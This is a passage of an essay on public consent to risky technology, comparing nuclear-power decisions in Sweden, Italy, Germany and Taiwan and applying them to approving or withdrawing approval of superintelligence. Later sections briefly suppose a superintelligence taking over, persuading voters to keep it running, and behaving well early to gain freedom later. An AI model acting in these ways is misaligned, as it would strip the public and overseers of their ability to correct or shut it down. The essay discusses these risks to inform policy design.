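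Seven months after the failed vote, the government changed its policy anyway. President Lai Ching-te cited growing demand for electricity, geopolitical risks and a European carbon charge on imports. Chao reports in *'Non-nuclear' homeland revisited* that 47.7 percent of DPP supporters now thought the advantages of nuclear power outweighed the disadvantages, up nearly 14 points since 2021. UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan* reports that the regulator approved the plan on 24 September 2026. Taipower must still carry it out and pass further checks before it can operate the Maanshan plant, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kehrtwende bei der Atomkraft*.

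The table compares opinion at the time of each decision with opinion about ten years later, except for Italy's 1987 vote, which it compares with the vote 24 years later.

| Decision | Opinion at the time | Opinion later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1980: expand, then phase out | 58% of votes for the two slower phase-outs | 57% for abolishing, 27% for keeping (1990) |
| Sweden, 2010: repeal the phase-out | 44% for keeping, 39% for abolishing | 31% for keeping, 49% for abolishing (2020) |
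| Italy, 1987: repeal support for reactors | Large majorities of votes | About 94% of votes against new reactors (2011) |
| Italy, 2011: no new reactors | About 94% of votes | Opposition still predominant (2021) |
| Germany, 2011: close all reactors by 2022 | 54% in favour | A third in favour (2023) |
| Taiwan, after 2016: close all reactors by 2025 | Opposition had grown since Fukushima | 66% for restarting Maanshan (2025) |

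The German and Taiwanese governments closed their last reactors after the public had turned against the closures. A later majority can fail to stop a decision even when stopping it is technically possible, because the people who would have to act are already committed to the decision.

### Control that comes too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

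When Sweden's first nuclear reactor started, few people knew enough to object. The country officially decided to abandon nuclear power after a referendum in 1980, but its dependence grew, and by the mid-1980s reactors supplied almost half of its electricity.

But countries can sometimes control a technology late, as Germany did when it closed its nuclear reactors. Deciding early can also prevent people from learning about a technology, as Europe's restrictions on GM crops did.

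Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct after discovering a mistake, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. On this view, a government that approves superintelligence should put at least as much effort into preserving the ability to stop it as into predicting whether the public will still want it.

### Support for more and support for what exists

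A fall in support does not always mean that people want to withdraw their consent. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien studied American opinion on government spending. When pollsters ask whether the government should spend more or less, he argued, people compare the level they want with the level they have:

relative preference = preferred level − actual level

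If spending rises while the level people prefer stays the same, fewer people will ask for more. Wlezien found that demand for more defence spending tended to fall after spending had risen, with a similar pattern for a group of social programmes.

Suppose most people want reactors to supply half of their country's electricity. Most will favour building more while reactors supply 30 percent, but few will once they supply 50 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about nuclear power. A rule that treated this fall in support for building more as a withdrawal of consent would shut down reactors that most people still want.

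Swedish polling provides some evidence for this thermostatic model. In 1999, 9 percent of Swedes wanted to invest more in nuclear power, and in 2024, after several reactors had closed, 34 percent did. But support also rose in other European countries when energy prices jumped in 2022, so the closures can't fully explain the increase. The model also doesn't explain the swings in whether Swedes wanted to keep nuclear power at all, because answers to that question reflect the preferred level itself.

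A prohibition on superintelligence could similarly lead fewer people to ask for stricter rules on AI, even if they still wanted the prohibition. Campaigners for building superintelligence could mistake the public's satisfaction with the prohibition for support for superintelligence. A poll would have to ask directly whether to keep the prohibition or, after approval, whether the system should keep operating.

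### Whether anyone could stop a superintelligence

Withdrawing consent works only while people can still stop the system. The kind of takeover Max Tegmark fears would end that ability at once.

Even a system that never resisted people might be hard to give up. Maanshan's last reactor supplied only about 3 percent of Taiwan's electricity when it closed. If hospitals, power grids and armies all depended on a superintelligence, switching it off could kill people. Voters might then keep it running even if they wished they had never approved it, so a majority for renewal would be weak evidence of consent.

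Copies would also make it harder to withdraw consent. Sweden could close Barsebäck without asking any other country to close a reactor, but a country that switched off its own superintelligence would still be exposed to copies or rival systems elsewhere.

### When the system can influence the vote

A superintelligence, or the company that ran it, might also persuade people to keep it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive existing AI models are, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

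The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, relative to the non-political conversation, and the AI models' lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
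| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, an AI model and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

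The AI models' main advantage seems to have been how much information they could write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at recognising false claims, which persuaded them about as much as accurate ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that factual detail mattered more than personalisation in one large set of studies, though another study found that messages tailored to a person's psychology worked better.

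When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign might therefore have little effect on a renewal vote held months later, but a large effect on one held within days.

Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Suppose voters oppose renewing approval for a superintelligence by 55 percent to 45. If AI models converted opponents at the same rate, talking to about a fifth of those opponents just before the vote would be enough to produce a majority for renewal. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because some people would have changed their answer anyway and real voters can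 ignore a chatbot.

The experiments did not test whether AI can persuade people to keep using AI, and the participants were volunteers in online studies. Opponents of renewal could also use persuasive AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies controlling such models could decide which positions the models will argue for. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than the models in these experiments, so public approval after its release would be weaker evidence of independent consent than a majority obtained before it existed.

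### Staged approval and expiry dates

Legislators could approve superintelligence in stages, for example by first allowing a system to work only on medical research and requiring new approval for each wider use. This would follow Collingridge's advice, since people could judge the results before they depended on the system. But people may not recognize the last stage at which they can still stop it. Some AI researchers also worry that a system could behave well in early stages to gain more freedom later.

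If approval had an expiry date, supporters would need to win a new majority to keep a technology in use, whereas under an ordinary law opponents need a majority to stop it. Taiwan's last reactor closed partly because its licence ran out, and low turnout in a later vote helped keep it closed. A similar default would make sense for superintelligence if running the system by mistake were much worse than stopping it by mistake.

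Legislatures do not always keep to expiry dates, however. Sweden's parliament set a 2010 deadline for phasing out nuclear power but abandoned it in 1997. The US Congress put expiry dates on some surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then repeatedly extended those powers until they lapsed in 2020. Renewing consent to superintelligence could easily become a routine vote once everyone relied on the system.

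Frequent renewal polls would create the opposite problem, because approval could lapse without any change in opinion. If support stayed at 52 percent, a poll of 1,000 people would fail to show a majority about one time in ten. With one such poll a year, the chance of approval lapsing within ten years would be about two in three. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring 60 percent support for approval but withdrawing approval only if support fell below 50 percent. If true support then fell to 55 percent, the chance of a poll of that size wrongly showing support below 50 percent would be less than one in 1,000.

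They would also need to define what counts as withdrawal. World Nuclear News' *Swedish support for nuclear continues to grow, poll shows* (2019) reports that 78 percent of Swedes supported nuclear power and 11 percent opposed it. In Axelsson and colleagues' figures for the same year, 43 percent wanted to abolish it. Much of the difference probably comes from people who wanted to run the existing reactors until they wore out. The first poll counted them as supporters, while the second counted them as wanting abolition if they did not want the reactors replaced.

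### Letting one accident decide

The main objection to a right of withdrawal is that a frightened public could use it after a single accident and regret it later. The clearest example is Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, since most Germans opposed closing the last plants in 2023. But their opposition does not show that the decision was wrong when it was made, because the war in Ukraine had since made it more expensive to do without nuclear power.

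Requiring opposition to last would prevent some hasty decisions. Holmberg and Hedberg estimate that Three Mile Island raised opposition in Sweden by 5 to 10 points for about half a year, and that Chernobyl raised it by 10 to 20 points for about two years. After Fukushima, support for a phase-out jumped by about 20 points, but two months later the increase had shrunk to 5. None of these increases alone would have been likely to trigger a rule that required opponents to stay ahead for three years.

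A waiting period would not prevent every mistake, though. After the first reaction to Fukushima faded, Swedish opposition to nuclear power grew again and reached 58 percent in 2017. In every annual survey from 2011 to 2021, more people wanted to abolish nuclear power than to keep it. A rule requiring opponents to lead for six years would have withdrawn approval in 2017, and one requiring ten years would have done so in 2021, but in 2022 a majority wanted to keep nuclear power.

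Waiting three years could also be disastrous if the accident was a sign that the superintelligence was dangerous, though that long a wait may be reasonable for a reactor that is running normally. Legislators could let regulators suspend a system immediately after an accident but allow permanent withdrawal only if opposition lasted. This would help only if the system could still be stopped, and a pause would do harm if people relied on the system for essential services. A long pause could also become permanent in practice. Taipower, for example, still hopes to restart reactors that closed in 2023 and 2025, but not those that closed in 2018 and 2019.
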